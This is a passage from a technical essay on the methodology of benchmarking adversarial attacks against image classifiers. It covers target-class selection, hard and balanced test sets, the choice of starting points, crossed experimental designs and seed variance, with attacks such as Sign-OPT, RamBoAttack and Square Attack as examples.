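| ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack | Mean distortion | 0.32 (untargeted) | 0.96 | 2.22 (least likely) |
| ImageNet, fast gradient sign | Success rate | 100% (untargeted) | 2% | 0% (least likely) |

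Fast gradient sign is a weak, single-step attack. On CIFAR-10, its success rate ranges from 1% to 99% depending on the target class. Carlini and Wagner's attack always succeeds, so the target affects only its distortion. A query-based attack with a tight query budget is likely to behave more like fast gradient sign.

The choice of target class can change which attack performs better. On CIFAR-10, an iterative version of the gradient sign attack needed less l-infinity distortion than Carlini and Wagner's attack for the easiest targets (0.0078 against 0.0092), but more for random targets (0.014 against 0.013) and the hardest targets (0.023 against 0.019).

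Best-case and worst-case results also depend on how many targets the experimenter tries. If an attack succeeds on 51% of random targets and its results on nine targets are independent, it will reach at least one target for 99.8% of images and all nine for 0.2%. The measured 99% and 1% are close to this. A best-case success rate is similar to a success rate after several restarts. Measuring it on CIFAR-10 takes up to nine query budgets per image, and the reported query count should include the queries used on every target.

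Including images that the model already misclassifies makes the best case look even easier, because the model already assigns them a wrong label and the attack doesn't need to change them. Carlini and Wagner point this out. Their CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 80%, so about 20% of the images probably have zero distortion. The mean distortion was 0.17 and would be about 0.21 without those images.

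Trying all 999 targets on ImageNet is usually impractical, so Carlini and Wagner approximated the best and worst cases with 100 random targets. Such a sample has only a 10% chance of containing the hardest target, and its easiest target will, on average, be about the tenth easiest overall. Both approximations are therefore less extreme than the true values.

AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for testing defended models, tries nine targets per image in its targeted attacks. That covers every wrong label on CIFAR-10 but fewer than 1% on ImageNet. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) shows two ImageNet images on which AutoAttack failed but an attack on another target succeeded. The successful targets ranked 18th and 52nd in the network's original scores. A high score is an imperfect guide to which target will be easiest, so trying only nine may miss easier targets and make a model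 look more robust than it is.

### Hard cases and the exhaustive test

An average over random targets can conceal large differences in success rate. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) gives an example from data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data to make the model misclassify a chosen image. The experiment paired each of 100 CIFAR-10 plane images with each of the nine other classes and ran eight trials for each of the 900 pairs. The average success rate was 78.94%, but the attack succeeded in every trial for 58.67% of the pairs and in fewer than 40% of trials for another 17.44%.

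Vo and colleagues looked for such differences in decision-based attacks by running each attack on every CIFAR-10 test image with every possible target. The 10,000 images, with nine targets each, gave 90,000 pairs of source and starting image. Each run had a budget of 50,000 queries, so testing one attack could take 4.5 billion queries.

Their main threshold for a hard case was a final l2 distortion of 0.9, three times the 0.3 that the HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT papers reported reaching after 10,000 queries. Whether a pair is hard also depends on the attack, so the same pair may be hard for Sign-OPT and easy for Boundary Attack.

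Their heat maps count the hard cases for each combination of source and target class, and these cases cluster in particular combinations. The starting images also affect the result, so they may explain some of the clustering. In one hard case, the source image was a car and the target was "dog". The gradient-estimating attacks stalled and did not reduce the distortion any further, even with 100,000 queries. In the easy case plotted beside it, the target was "bird". The next-label rule always pairs cars with birds, so an experimenter who used it would never have tried car to dog.

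RamBoAttack had fewer hard cases than Sign-OPT or HopSkipJump, but how many fewer depended on the threshold. It had about a tenth as many at thresholds from 0.9 to 1.1, about a fifth as many at 0.8, and about half as many at 0.7. Anyone who reports a count of hard cases should therefore give it for several thresholds.

The exhaustive comparison on CIFAR-10 took 627 hours with two graphics cards. The ImageNet validation set has almost 50 million combinations of image and target, 555 times as many as the CIFAR-10 test set. At the same speed per run, an exhaustive comparison on ImageNet would take about 40 years, and it would actually take longer because ImageNet images are larger and slower to process.

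### The balanced set, step by step

Vo and colleagues proposed a smaller test because they considered the random and next-label rules likely to miss hard cases. It works as follows:

1. Choose N source classes and draw n images at random from each.
2. For each source class, draw m different target classes. Two source classes may share some of their targets.
3. For each target class, choose a starting image from a pool.
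4. Run every attack on each image with every target drawn for its class, which makes N × n × m runs per attack.

The CIFAR-10 experiments use N = 10, n = 10 and m = 9, which gives 900 runs and covers all 90 class pairs with ten images each. The ImageNet experiments use N = 200, n = 1 and m = 5, which gives 1,000 runs.

Their criticism applies fully to the next-label rule, which always leaves out 80 of the 90 CIFAR-10 pairs. It is weaker for random targets. About a third of the pairs will be missing from 100 random draws, but 900 draws will almost certainly include all of them. At that size, the balanced set still has the advantage of exactly ten images per pair, while random draws would give some pairs five and others fifteen.

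On ImageNet, the balanced set covers 1,000 class pairs, as many as 1,000 random draws with one image per class, but it has only 200 source images, from a fifth of the source classes. Results for the same image tend to be similar, which makes the average less precise. If the correlation between results for one image were 0.3, the variance would be 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large by the formula in the previous section, and the average would be as precise as one from about 455 independent runs. The balanced set does let the experimenter see how much the result for a single image changes with the target, which a design with one target per image can't show.

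### Do hard sets favour the new attack?

Vo and colleagues also tested the attacks on only hard cases. Hard set A contains 400 CIFAR-10 pairs on which Boundary Attack still had a distortion of at least 0.9 after 50,000 queries, and hard set B contains 400 such pairs for Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump. For ImageNet, they collected 120 pairs on which the distortion from Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump stayed at 15 or above. RamBoAttack reached clearly lower distortions on all three sets.

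The hard sets are biased against the rival attacks because those attacks' failures determined which pairs were included. Suppose two attacks are equally good, and each fails on a random 10% of pairs, independently of the other. On the pairs where attack A failed, A has a success rate of 0% and B has one of 90%. But A would also succeed on 90% of those pairs if it were rerun with new random seeds. Real failures are due partly to the pair and partly to luck, so a hard set exaggerates the new attack's lead to an unknown extent.

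To address this concern, Vo and colleagues used the same criteria to build hard set D from 115 pairs on which RamBoAttack itself had failed. RamBoAttack still had lower mean and median distortions and higher success rates than its rivals on this set, especially with 25,000 queries and at distortion limits above 1.0. This suggests that its lead on the other hard sets did not come only from how the pairs were selected.

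This is good evidence that selection alone doesn't explain RamBoAttack's lead over these attacks. It is weaker evidence about other attacks, because RamBoAttack starts with HopSkipJump or Sign-OPT, and where it fails, the attack it started with has usually stalled already. An unrelated attack might do much better on the 115 pairs.

The balanced sets avoid the problem because nobody chose their pairs by looking at failures. On CIFAR-10, with 50,000 queries and a distortion limit of 0.3, the better RamBoAttack variant succeeded on 60.1% of pairs and Sign-OPT on 59.1%. RamBoAttack's advantage on CIFAR-10 is therefore mostly that it avoids very bad results, which barely changes the success rate at a single low limit. On ImageNet its lead in success rate was larger, at 93.1% against 82.0% for HopSkipJump.

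An experimenter can make the hard set fairer by selecting the pairs using an attack that isn't part of the comparison, or by including the pairs on which any compared attack failed and then rerunning all the attacks on them with new seeds. Either way, the paper should state what share of all tested pairs the hard set represents, since an improvement on 1% of pairs has little effect on the average.

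### Which rule to use

For a general comparison of attacks, the best default is one target class per image, drawn uniformly at random. The experimenter should draw the targets once, use them for every attack and publish the list. If the number of runs is fixed, adding images improves the estimate of the average more than adding targets for the same images. To compare a new attack with a published result, the experimenter should use the published targets or, if they aren't available, rerun the older attack.

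To find out which class pairs resist an attack, the experimenter needs several images for every pair. The balanced set provides these for CIFAR-10 with 900 runs, but on ImageNet, testing every pair is feasible only within a small group of classes chosen in advance.

A test of a defended model should usually report the result for the easiest target class, because an attacker who only wants to cause an error can choose that class. The report should give the number of targets tried and count the queries used on all of them. If only certain errors would be dangerous, such as classifying a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the test should target those errors.

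A claim that an attack can reach any label requires results for the worst case over all targets. On ImageNet, using only the least-likely label is a less certain substitute that takes fewer attack runs. The next-label rule is suitable for checking that a code change hasn't altered a program's results, but it covers too few class pairs to measure how well an attack works.

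## Choosing the starting points

A decision-based attack has to start from an image that the model already misclassifies or, in a targeted attack, already assigns the target label, because small changes near the source image don't change the model's label. At the decision boundary, some small changes keep the label the attacker wants and others lose it, so the labels can guide the search. The starting image determines how far the search has to go and which part of the boundary it explores.

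### How a search gets stuck

Once they reach the boundary, most attacks make small changes to the image and keep those that bring it closer to the source. Suppose the source lies at the origin of a plane and two separate regions have the target label. The nearest point of the eastern region is 3 units away, and the nearest point of the northern region is 1 unit away. An attack that starts in the east moves along the edge of that region to the point at distance 3. Every neighbouring point either is farther from the source or lacks the target label, so the search stops at this local minimum. Further queries don't help because the attack never tests a point in the north.

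Vo and colleagues drew a curved boundary in a plane that has this kind of trap. Even the attacks that had never found the nearest point on the boundary could reach it from a different starting point.

Attacks on real networks can also get trapped in local minima. In *BOSH*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2019) mapped the decision boundary of an MNIST network on the plane through the final directions of two attack runs. The map showed two local minima, and the starting region determined which one the attack reached. Because they chose the plane to contain two minima, the map shows that such minima exist but not how common they are.

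### The usual starts and what they cost

For an untargeted attack, the experimenter can submit random noise until the model gives it a wrong label. Noise rarely gets one particular label out of a thousand, so targeted attacks usually start from an image of the target class. Either way, the attack then finds the boundary by repeatedly halving the line between the starting point and the source image. Narrowing a line of length 60 down to 0.001 takes 16 queries.

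An attacker who has many images of the target class can start from the one closest to the source. This takes no queries, since the attacker can compute the distances without the model. But the closest image doesn't always lead to the closest point on the boundary. To find that point, the attacker has to test several directions and keep the one in which the label changes at the shortest distance from the source.

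Testing 100 directions with a full search along each would take 1,600 queries. It is cheaper to check each new direction first with one query at the best distance so far. If the label there is not the one the attacker wants, the new direction is no better, and the attacker can drop it. (This assumes that the label changes only once along the line.) With directions in random order, the k-th is the best so far with probability 1/k, so the expected number of full searches is

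1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.2.

The whole selection then takes about 99 + 5.2 × 16 ≈ 182 queries.

| Start | Type of attack | Queries before the search along the boundary begins |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Untargeted | One per attempt, then about 16 |
| Random image of the target class | Targeted | One to check the label, then about 16 |
| Closest of many images of the target class | Targeted | One to check the label, then about 16 |
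| Best of 100 directions | Either | About 180 |

The queries used to choose a starting point count towards the budget. Selecting from 100 directions uses 18% of a 1,000-query budget but less than 0.4% of a 50,000-query budget.

Choosing starting images from a pool of candidates, as in the evaluation protocols of Vo and colleagues, can also make a comparison less fair. If each attack selects its own best candidate, the attacks may start from different images even though they have the same source and target class.

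### How much the result depends on the start

In one example, Vo and colleagues tried to get a picture of a car classified as "dog", starting from each of two dog pictures. Boundary Attack ended with less distortion when it started from the first dog picture, while Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump did better from the second. Because a starting image can be good for one attack and bad for another, an experiment with only one per source image may favour an attack by luck.

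They then tested this on a larger scale with CIFAR-10. For each pair of source image and target class, they drew ten starting images at random from those the network classified correctly, and ran every attack from each with a budget of 50,000 queries. They used four sets of pairs:

- two subsets of 100 hard cases, one on which Boundary Attack had failed and one on which Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump had failed;
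- 100 pairs on which all these attacks had reached a distortion of 0.6 or less;
- a subset of the balanced set.

With 100 pairs, each attack can use 50 million queries on one subset.

On the hard subsets, the distortion reached by the older attacks varied widely with the starting image, while RamBoAttack had a lower mean distortion and a smaller standard deviation on almost every pair. On the easy pairs, all the attacks performed about equally well. The balanced subset is the most informative, because the hard subsets were bound to make the older attacks look bad. On the balanced subset too, RamBoAttack's distortions were mostly lower and less variable than those of the other attacks.

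The results appear only as bubble charts, where each bubble's vertical position shows the mean and its size shows the standard deviation, so readers can't tell by how much the attacks differ. A standard deviation estimated from ten values is also imprecise, since the true one could plausibly be 0.7 to 1.8 times as large. A single bubble is therefore weak evidence, but a consistent difference across a hundred bubbles is harder to attribute to chance.

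Xiao and colleagues used far more starts but only one MNIST image. Sign-OPT ended with l2 distortions between 1.36 and 1.55 from about 400 random starts. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack ended between 1.41 and 1.47, a range about a third as wide. Xiao and colleagues also tested a gradient boosting model, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees and has a much more jagged boundary. Sign-OPT's results on that model ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, so one run could overstate the smallest distortion threefold.

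Xiao and colleagues conclude that decision-based attacks are much more sensitive to their starting points than white-box attacks. However, Sign-OPT also draws random vectors throughout its search, so two runs from the same start can end differently. Unless the experimenter fixes those draws, the spread across starts includes their effect. Carlini and Wagner's attack follows the exact gradient and has no such draws, so part of the difference between the two ranges may come from Sign-OPT's random draws rather than the starts. The same problem affects the ten-start experiment.

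To separate the two sources, the experimenter can also run the attack several times from one start. If the two effects are independent, their variances add:

(spread across starts, one run each)² = (effect of the start)² + (effect of the other draws)².

If the standard deviation is 0.5 across ten starts and 0.3 across repeated runs from one start, the start alone accounts for a standard deviation of √(0.25 − 0.09) = 0.4. The 0.3 should be estimated from repeated runs at several starts, because results may vary more from some starts than from others.

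An attacker can exploit this variation by running the attack from many starts and keeping the best result, but this takes many more queries. Over 100 MNIST images, Xiao and colleagues measured an average distortion of 1.07 for Sign-OPT with one start per image, using 25,456 queries. Thirty starts reduced the distortion to 0.98 but took 771,283 queries, and a hundred starts reduced it to 0.91 but took 2.6 million.

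Their own method, BOSH, runs 30 starts for a while, discards the worst, and replaces them with new directions similar to the best ones so far. It also reached 0.91, using 252,014 queries, which is a tenth of what a hundred full runs use but still ten times what one run uses. Their main results table lists ImageNet success rates of 81% for BOSH and 59% for plain Sign-OPT but omits the query counts, so a reader could easily assume that both methods used the same number of queries.

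### Starts designed to save queries

An attacker can construct a starting image instead of choosing an existing one. Diehl, Brunner and Knoll (2019) argue in *Copy and Paste* that a good starting image should be close to the source and differ from it only in a small area. The attack can then leave all the other pixels unchanged, which makes the search space much smaller.

One method cuts out the part of a target-class image that matters most for its label, such as the face of a lion, and blends it into the source image. To find that part, it uses a second network to which the attacker has full access. It creates 50 candidates with patches of random size and position, sorts them by distance from the source image, and submits them in that order until the victim model returns the target label. This usually takes no more than ten queries.

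Diehl and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet images with random target classes, using an improved version of Boundary Attack against Inception-v3. An attack counted as successful once its l2 distortion fell below 25.89. The query counts include the queries used to find the starting point.

| Start | Search settings | Success after 1,000 queries | Success after 15,000 queries | Median queries |
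|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest image of the target class | Original | 9% | 80% | 5,485 |
| Pasted patch | Original | 38% | 90% | 1,541 |
| Pasted patch | Retuned | 49% | 96% | 1,028 |

The median number of queries fell by 81%, from 5,485 to 1,028. On its own, starting from the pasted patch cut the median by 72%, and retuning the search removed a third of the remaining queries. The patch's advantage depends heavily on the query budget. With the original settings, it quadrupled the success rate at 1,000 queries but added only ten percentage points at 15,000.

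Some of the pasted images were already within the distortion limit and needed no further changes. One of them, a picture with a patch of a garter snake, took a single query. This is possible because the l2 norm lets an attacker concentrate the whole change in one place. On a picture of 299 by 299 pixels, a distortion of 25.89 allows a change of 0.05 in every value, or a change of 0.5, half the full brightness range, in a patch of about 30 by 30 pixels. Diehl and colleagues themselves object that an image visibly containing both a car and a dog should not count as adversarial. Such a start can lower the query count without revealing much about the model's weaknesses.

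More recent work treats the start as a separate stage of the attack. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Structure Estimation under Label-Only Oracles via Spectral Sensitivity*, write that most black-box attacks focus on the search and start from noise, a random image or the same change to every pixel value. Their untargeted attack, DPAttack, starts from noise with the same mix of coarse and fine patterns as the source image, because they found that standard networks tend to be most sensitive to the patterns that vary most in ordinary images. It then raises or lowers each pixel value by the same amount, according to the sign of the noise.

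Geometry helps explain why the type of noise matters. If the boundary near the image is roughly flat, the distance to it in a given direction is the shortest distance divided by the cosine of the angle between that direction and the shortest route. For noise spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture, this cosine is typically about 1/388, so the attack has to travel hundreds of times the shortest distance. Noise concentrated in patterns the network is sensitive to can have a larger cosine and reach the boundary sooner.

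On ResNet-50, Liu and colleagues measured how far each start was from the source once it had reached the boundary:

| Start | Median l-infinity distance | Median l2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.341 | 46.7 |
| Uniform noise | 0.318 | 48.6 |
| Random image of another class | 0.364 | 54.2 |
| DPAttack's noise | 0.069 | 26.1 |

The new start is about five times closer than Gaussian noise in the l-infinity norm but less than twice as close in the l2 norm. Much of the fivefold difference arises because its changes are all the same size, while Gaussian noise changes a few values far more than the rest, and the l-infinity norm measures only the largest change. Experimenters should therefore compare starts in the norm that the attack will use.

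### When a better start looks like a better search

A new attack often changes both the starting point and the search, and a results table usually shows only their combined effect. With an l-infinity limit of 0.05, one version of DPAttack succeeded on 37% of 200 ImageNet images within ten queries, while ADBA, the strongest older attack in the comparison, succeeded on none. Ten queries allow little searching, so this lead must come mostly from the starting point. At 50 queries the success rates were 51.5% and 22.5%, and at 1,000 they were 95.5% and 93.5%. A reader who saw only the 50-query results might credit the new search with a lead that the attack already had when the search began.

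That version also had an advantage that the query count doesn't reflect. It used the pattern size with the highest average success rate across the budgets, which an attacker couldn't know in advance. The version that selects the size during the attack had no successes within five queries but reached a 39.5% success rate within 20.

Liu and colleagues also ran Bounce, an untargeted attack that estimates the direction of the boundary much as HopSkipJump does, from both random starts and what they call targeted ones. With a budget of 50 queries, the success rate was 6.0% from random starts and 17.0% from targeted ones. With 5,000 queries, the rates were 19.0% and 22.5%, a difference of only seven images out of 200. The success rate from targeted starts was higher with 500 queries (25.5%) than with 5,000, which can't happen within a single run. The budgets must therefore have had separate runs,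 and differences of a few points between them may be chance.

An experimenter can separate the effect of the starting point from that of the search by running each search with each start on the same images, which is called a crossed design. Andriushchenko and colleagues published results from one when they tested the parts of Square Attack on 1,000 ImageNet images, using ResNet-50 and a limit of 10,000 queries. Because the attack is score-based, it can use the scores of images that the model still classifies correctly, so the starts only have to stay within the distortion limit.

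| Search | Start: uniform random noise | Start: vertical stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels, each with its own random sign | Mean 393, median 132 | Mean 401, median 48 |
| Squares, one random sign per colour channel | Mean 91, median 26 | Mean 73, median 11 |

All four combinations had a failure rate of 0.0%, so failed runs don't distort the query counts. Someone who compared only the top left cell with the bottom right would see the median fall from 132 to 11, a factor of 12. The crossed table shows where it comes from. Let m(i, j) be the median for search i with start j, where 1 is the old version and 2 the new. Then

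m(1,1) / m(2,2) = [m(1,1) / m(2,1)] × [m(2,1) / m(2,2)]

12 ≈ 5.1 × 2.4.

The first factor is the effect of the new search with the old start, and the second is the effect of the new start with the new search. If the start is changed first, it contributes a factor of 2.8 and the search contributes 4.4. The search matters more in either order, but the start more than halves the median.

The means lead to a different conclusion, since stripes reduce the mean by only 20% with squares and not at all with scattered pixels. A good start mainly helps on easy images, where the attack may succeed almost immediately. The mean depends mostly on difficult images, where a good start makes little difference. A claim about a start should therefore include both figures.

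The two orders give similar factors here, but they could differ in other cases. When the benefit of a start depends on the search, the two interact, and neither has a single effect to report. Such an interaction is likely with the pasted patches, because a search that changes only the pixels that differ from the source gains more from a small patch than from a full image. Diehl and colleagues ran three of the four combinations, omitting the retuned search with the closest image. Without that combination, one can't tell whether the new settings are better in general or only suit the pasted starts.

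To run a crossed design, the experimenter changes the code so that every search accepts a starting point as input. They then create one starting point of each kind for every source image and target class, save it, and give the same file to every search. Drawing a new one for each search would reintroduce the random variation that the design is meant to remove. The queries used to create a starting point count towards the query budget of every run that uses it. Most searches come tuned for their own starting point, so the experimenter can either keep the published settings throughout or tune every combination of search and starting point with the same effort on separate images.

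Testing two searches with each of two starts takes twice as many runs as an ordinary comparison of two attacks. If that takes too much compute, the experimenter can run all four combinations on a random subset of the images. A check that takes even less compute is to report the success rate of each start before any search. Some combinations may be impossible. For instance, a decision-based search can't use Square Attack's stripes on images where they leave the label unchanged.

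### Runs that never find a valid start

An attack can't begin if the model gives every noise image the correct label, or if none of the candidates has the target label. The experimenter should count such a run as a failure and keep the image in the total, because a real attacker would have failed too.

Leaving out the images for which an attack finds no starting point can reverse a ranking. Suppose attack A finds no starting point for 100 of 1,000 images and succeeds on 810 of the other 900. Attack B finds one for every image and succeeds on 850. If the 100 images are left out of A's results, its success rate is 90%, against 85% for B, although A succeeded on 40 fewer images. The excluded images are probably also harder than average, so A is evaluated on easier images than B.

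A run that finds no starting point has no distortion to report. For the median, the experimenter can treat the missing distortion as infinite, and the median remains finite as long as fewer than half of the runs fail. A single infinite value would make the mean infinite, so the mean should cover only images on which every attack found a starting point, and it should be reported with the number of images excluded.

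A fallback method can prevent many failures. If none of the 50 pasted candidates works, Diehl and colleagues suggest adjusting the procedure, enlarging the patch or starting from a complete image of the target class. They didn't need to in their own test, where they found a valid start for every image. The experimenter should choose the fallback before the first run and count the queries used on failed candidates.

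Checking the starting images in advance also prevents failures. Vo and colleagues use only starting images that the victim model classifies correctly, so every targeted run can begin. An attacker would need at least one query per image for this check. That hardly matters with a budget of 50,000 queries, but with a budget of 50, rejecting five images would use a tenth of the budget.

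## Repeating runs with different random seeds

An experimenter can measure how much an attack's random draws affect its results by repeating the experiment with different random seeds. But each repeat takes as many queries as the original experiment, and those queries could be used on new images instead. The better use depends on how much of the variation in results comes from the random draws and how much comes from differences between images.

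### The variance of an average

Suppose an experimenter attacks N images, and does this R times with new seeds. Each pass over all the images is a repeat. Let x(i, r) be the result for image i in repeat r. It may be a query count, a distortion, or simply 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. One can write it as a sum of four parts:

x(i, r) = μ + a(i) + b(i, r) + c(r).

Here μ is the average the experimenter wants to know, and a(i) is how far image i departs from that average because the image is easier or harder to attack than most. The term b(i, r) is the random variation specific to the run on image i in repeat r. The term c(r) is random variation shared by all images in repeat r, for example because the attack relies on a network that the experimenter trained once for the whole repeat. The standard deviations of a, b and c are s_image, s_seed and s_shared, respectively.

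The average over all runs contains N different values of a, N × R values of b and only R values of c. Averaging n independent values divides their variance by n, so if the parts are independent,

variance of the average = s_image²/N + s_seed²/(NR) + s_shared²/R.

More repeats don't reduce the first term, and more images don't reduce the last one. Many query-based attacks make new random draws for each image, so their s_shared is zero.

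In that case, if the experimenter can do T runs in total, then N = T/R and the variance is (R × s_image² + s_seed²)/T, which is smallest when R = 1. For a fixed number of runs, using more images therefore always reduces the variance more than using more seeds. The size of the difference depends on ρ = s_image²/(s_image² + s_seed²), the share of the variance that lies between images. The table gives the standard error of an 80% success rate for 1,000 runs.

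| Design | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 images, 1 repeat | 1.3 points | 1.3 points | 1.3 points |
| 500 images, 2 repeats | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 200 images, 5 repeats | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| 100 images, 10 repeats | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.8 |

Repeats become worthwhile when there are no more images to add. For a claim about the full CIFAR-10 test set, the first term is zero and only new seeds can make the result more precise. Repeats also help when preparing an image takes a lot of work and the preparation can be reused. If preparation takes as much work as k runs, the best number of repeats is about √k × s_seed/s_image, which is two if k is 4 and the two standard deviations are equal. Repeats also matter more when an experiment compares two attacks on the same images, since much of the variation between images then cancels out.

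### Measuring seed noise takes two repeats

With one repeat, the experimenter can still calculate a valid standard error. The results vary between images with variance s_image² + s_seed², and dividing this by N gives the first two terms of the formula. But with only one result per image, the experimenter can't tell how much of the variance comes from the images and how much from the seeds.

Repeating the attack on the same images with a different seed makes it possible to separate variation due to the seed from variation between images. If the two results for an image differ by d, the average of d²/2 over all images estimates s_seed², the variance due to the seed. When results are recorded as 1 for success and 0 for failure, this average is half the share of images on which the two runs disagree.

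Suppose an attack is run twice on each of 200 images and succeeds both times on 140, once on 24 and neither time on 36. The success rate is 76%. The repeats disagree on 12% of the images, so s_seed² is half that, or 0.06. The total variance of a single result is 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.182, which leaves 0.122 for s_image². Two thirds of the variance therefore comes from differences between images.

Many papers instead calculate one overall average per repeat and report the standard deviation of those averages, which discards most of the information. The 24 disagreements in the example give s_seed to within about 20%, but the standard deviation of ten overall averages could plausibly be wrong by a factor of almost two. Storing the result of every run takes no extra work and allows the better estimate.

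The overall averages can still reveal luck shared by all images in a repeat. If s_seed² is 0.06, the difference in success rate between two repeats on 200 images should have a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. A difference of ten points would suggest shared luck.

### Ten seeds for Square Attack

Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack with ten seeds against an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a small adversarially trained network on MNIST, using 1,000 images from each dataset. The table gives means and standard deviations over the ten repeats. The last column gives the seed noise in a single run, estimated from the spread of the mean query count by assuming independent draws for each image.

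| Victim model and distortion limit | Attack result | Mean queries | Median queries | Implied s_seed, in queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, l-infinity 0.05 | Failure rate 0.0 ± 0.0% | 72 ± 2 | 11 ± 1 | 63 |
| ImageNet, l2 5 | Failure rate 0.6 ± 0.1% | 638 ± 12 | 163 ± 8 | 380 |
| MNIST, l-infinity 0.3 | Robust accuracy 87.0 ± 0.1% | 299 ± 47 | 52 ± 7 | About 500 |
| MNIST, l2 2 | Robust accuracy 16.0 ± 1.4% | 1,454 ± 71 | 742 ± 78 | About 2,000 |

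In the first row, the attack succeeded on essentially all 1,000 images, so s_seed is about 2 × √1,000 ≈ 63 queries. (Because the 2 is rounded, s_seed could be anywhere from 47 to 79.) The average of 72 ± 2 queries is stable because it covers 1,000 images. On a single image, changing the seed shifts the query count by nearly as much as the average itself. With only 20 images, the seed noise in the average would be 14 queries instead of 2.

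The MNIST l-infinity result of 299 ± 47 is much less stable. Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest that a robust network is harder to attack, so a lucky start or a lucky square makes more difference. The calculation supports this, since s_seed is about eight times as large as in the first row. The small number of successful attacks also adds to the spread. The query count covers only successful attacks, and with a robust accuracy of 87%, at most 130 of the 1,000 attacks can succeed. With the same noise per run, 1,000 successes would have given a spread of about 17 queries instead of 47. The set of successful images also changes between repeats, and one extra image that succeeds after 9,000 queries raises an average over 130 images by about 66.

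The spread in the robust accuracy of 16.0 ± 1.4% is harder to explain. Seed noise in a success rate is greatest when the attack has the same chance of succeeding on every image. Even then, an 84% chance on each of 1,000 images would give a standard deviation of only 1.2 points, and real images differ in difficulty, which reduces it further. The measured 1.4 could exceed this maximum by chance, as ten repeats don't determine a standard deviation very precisely. The outcomes may also have been correlated across images, which would happen if a program processed images in batches and put each new square at the same position on every image in the batch.

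Seed noise can't explain Square Attack's l-infinity lead on ImageNet or its l2 lead over Bandits. In the l-infinity test, Square Attack averaged 72 queries, while SignHunter, the closest competitor, averaged 129.

The spread across seeds doesn't measure how much a result depends on the choice of images. In the same paper, 50 restarts of Square Attack per image left an MNIST network with a robust accuracy of 88.25% on 10,000 images. The seed test attacked the same network with one run per image and left only 87.0% on 1,000 images. Fifty attempts can't do worse than one of those attempts on the same images, so the difference must come mainly from the images or from differences in settings. The difference of 1.25 points is about twelve times the seed standard deviation of 0.1 points, but it is unremarkable because drawing 1,000 images at random gives a standard error of about one point.

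### Draws that all images share

The formula's last term, s_shared²/R, matters when an attack has a component that the experimenter makes once and then uses on every image. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022), a paper on transfer attacks, trains a generator, a network that turns an ordinary image into an adversarial one, and lists results for several seeds. The seeds presumably changed how the generator was trained. Across the listed runs, the attacked model's accuracy ranged from 41.0% to 44.0% on ImageNet and from 57.4% to 62.0% on a dataset of aircraft pictures, and it varied by less than one point on CIFAR-10. If the generator's training caused these differences, testing more images with one generator would not have revealed them.

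Some methods combine both kinds of luck. In *Adversarial Example Games*, Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020) train a generator that also takes random numbers as input, so it can produce many altered versions of an image. All images share the trained generator, while the random input can be new for each one. Ten new random inputs per image would measure s_seed for this method, but measuring s_shared requires training the generator again.

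For a component like this, the number of repeats determines how well we can estimate the spread and the average. Suppose the shared term dominates, and the overall averages from R repeats follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s.

| Repeats | True standard deviation, as a multiple of the calculated one | 95% interval for the average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 to 32 | ± 9.0 s |
| 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 | ± 2.5 s |
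| 5 | 0.6 to 2.9 | ± 1.2 s |
| 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 | ± 0.7 s |

Two repeats are nearly useless for measuring shared luck, although they were enough to measure s_seed. Attacking 200 images twice gives 200 separate comparisons of run luck, but only one of shared luck. Five repeats are a reasonable minimum if a shared component plays a large part in the attack.

A script can also give every image the same random choices by accident, if it resets the random number generator to the same seed before each one. Square Attack then puts the same stripes and the same first square on every image. On VGG-16-BN, where the stripes alone were enough for the attack to succeed on at least half of the images, a lucky pattern would improve the results of the whole experiment. The average would still look precise, because the usual standard error assumes that the random choices are independent across images.

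### Two later seed checks

Croce and colleagues also checked how much the robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack varies across random seeds for a few models on their leaderboard. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images for which the previous attacks failed. If one attack fails on an image because of an unlucky seed, a later one may still succeed, which should make the combined result less dependent on the seed.

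A little seed noise can matter on a leaderboard because neighbouring entries are often close. In one version of the CIFAR-10 ranking, the models in places 17 to 19 had robust accuracies of 57.14%, 57.14% and 57.09%. On 10,000 test images, 0.05 points is five images. Suppose each model had only 50 images on which AutoAttack had a 50% chance of success. The difference between two models would then have a standard deviation of five images, so a new seed could easily reverse the order of models five images apart. The gap of 0.69 points between first and second place is much less likely to be reversed.

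The other check comes from Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*. A diffusion model generates images by removing noise in steps. Their attack turns the source image partly into noise, then uses the diffusion model to rebuild it. During rebuilding, the attack uses the victim model's scores to change the diffusion model's internal version of the image. They ran four settings with seeds 0, 1 and 2 on 1,000 ImageNet images and eleven victim models. The table shows the victim models' average accuracy after the attack.

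| Setting | Queries per image, at most | Accuracy over three seeds | Separate run in the main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic attack | 360 | 21.4 ± 0.2% | 21.3% |
| Guidance towards the runner-up class | 365 | 14.9 ± 0.1% | 14.6% |
| Search for a better text prompt | 665 | 15.7 ± 0.1% | 15.4% |
| Basic attack, doubled query budget | 720 | 12.1 ± 0.3% | 12.1% |

They conclude that the settings differ by more than the variation across seeds. This is true of the averages, but not of every victim model. On ResNet-50, the prompt search did better in the separate run in the main results, leaving an accuracy of 13.5% against 14.4% for the runner-up guidance. Over three seeds the order reversed, with 14.5% for the prompt search and 13.7% for the guidance. On ViT-B, the guidance led by 3.4 points in the single run but by only 1.2 points over three seeds. Someone who used the main results to choose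 a setting for one network could easily have chosen the wrong one.

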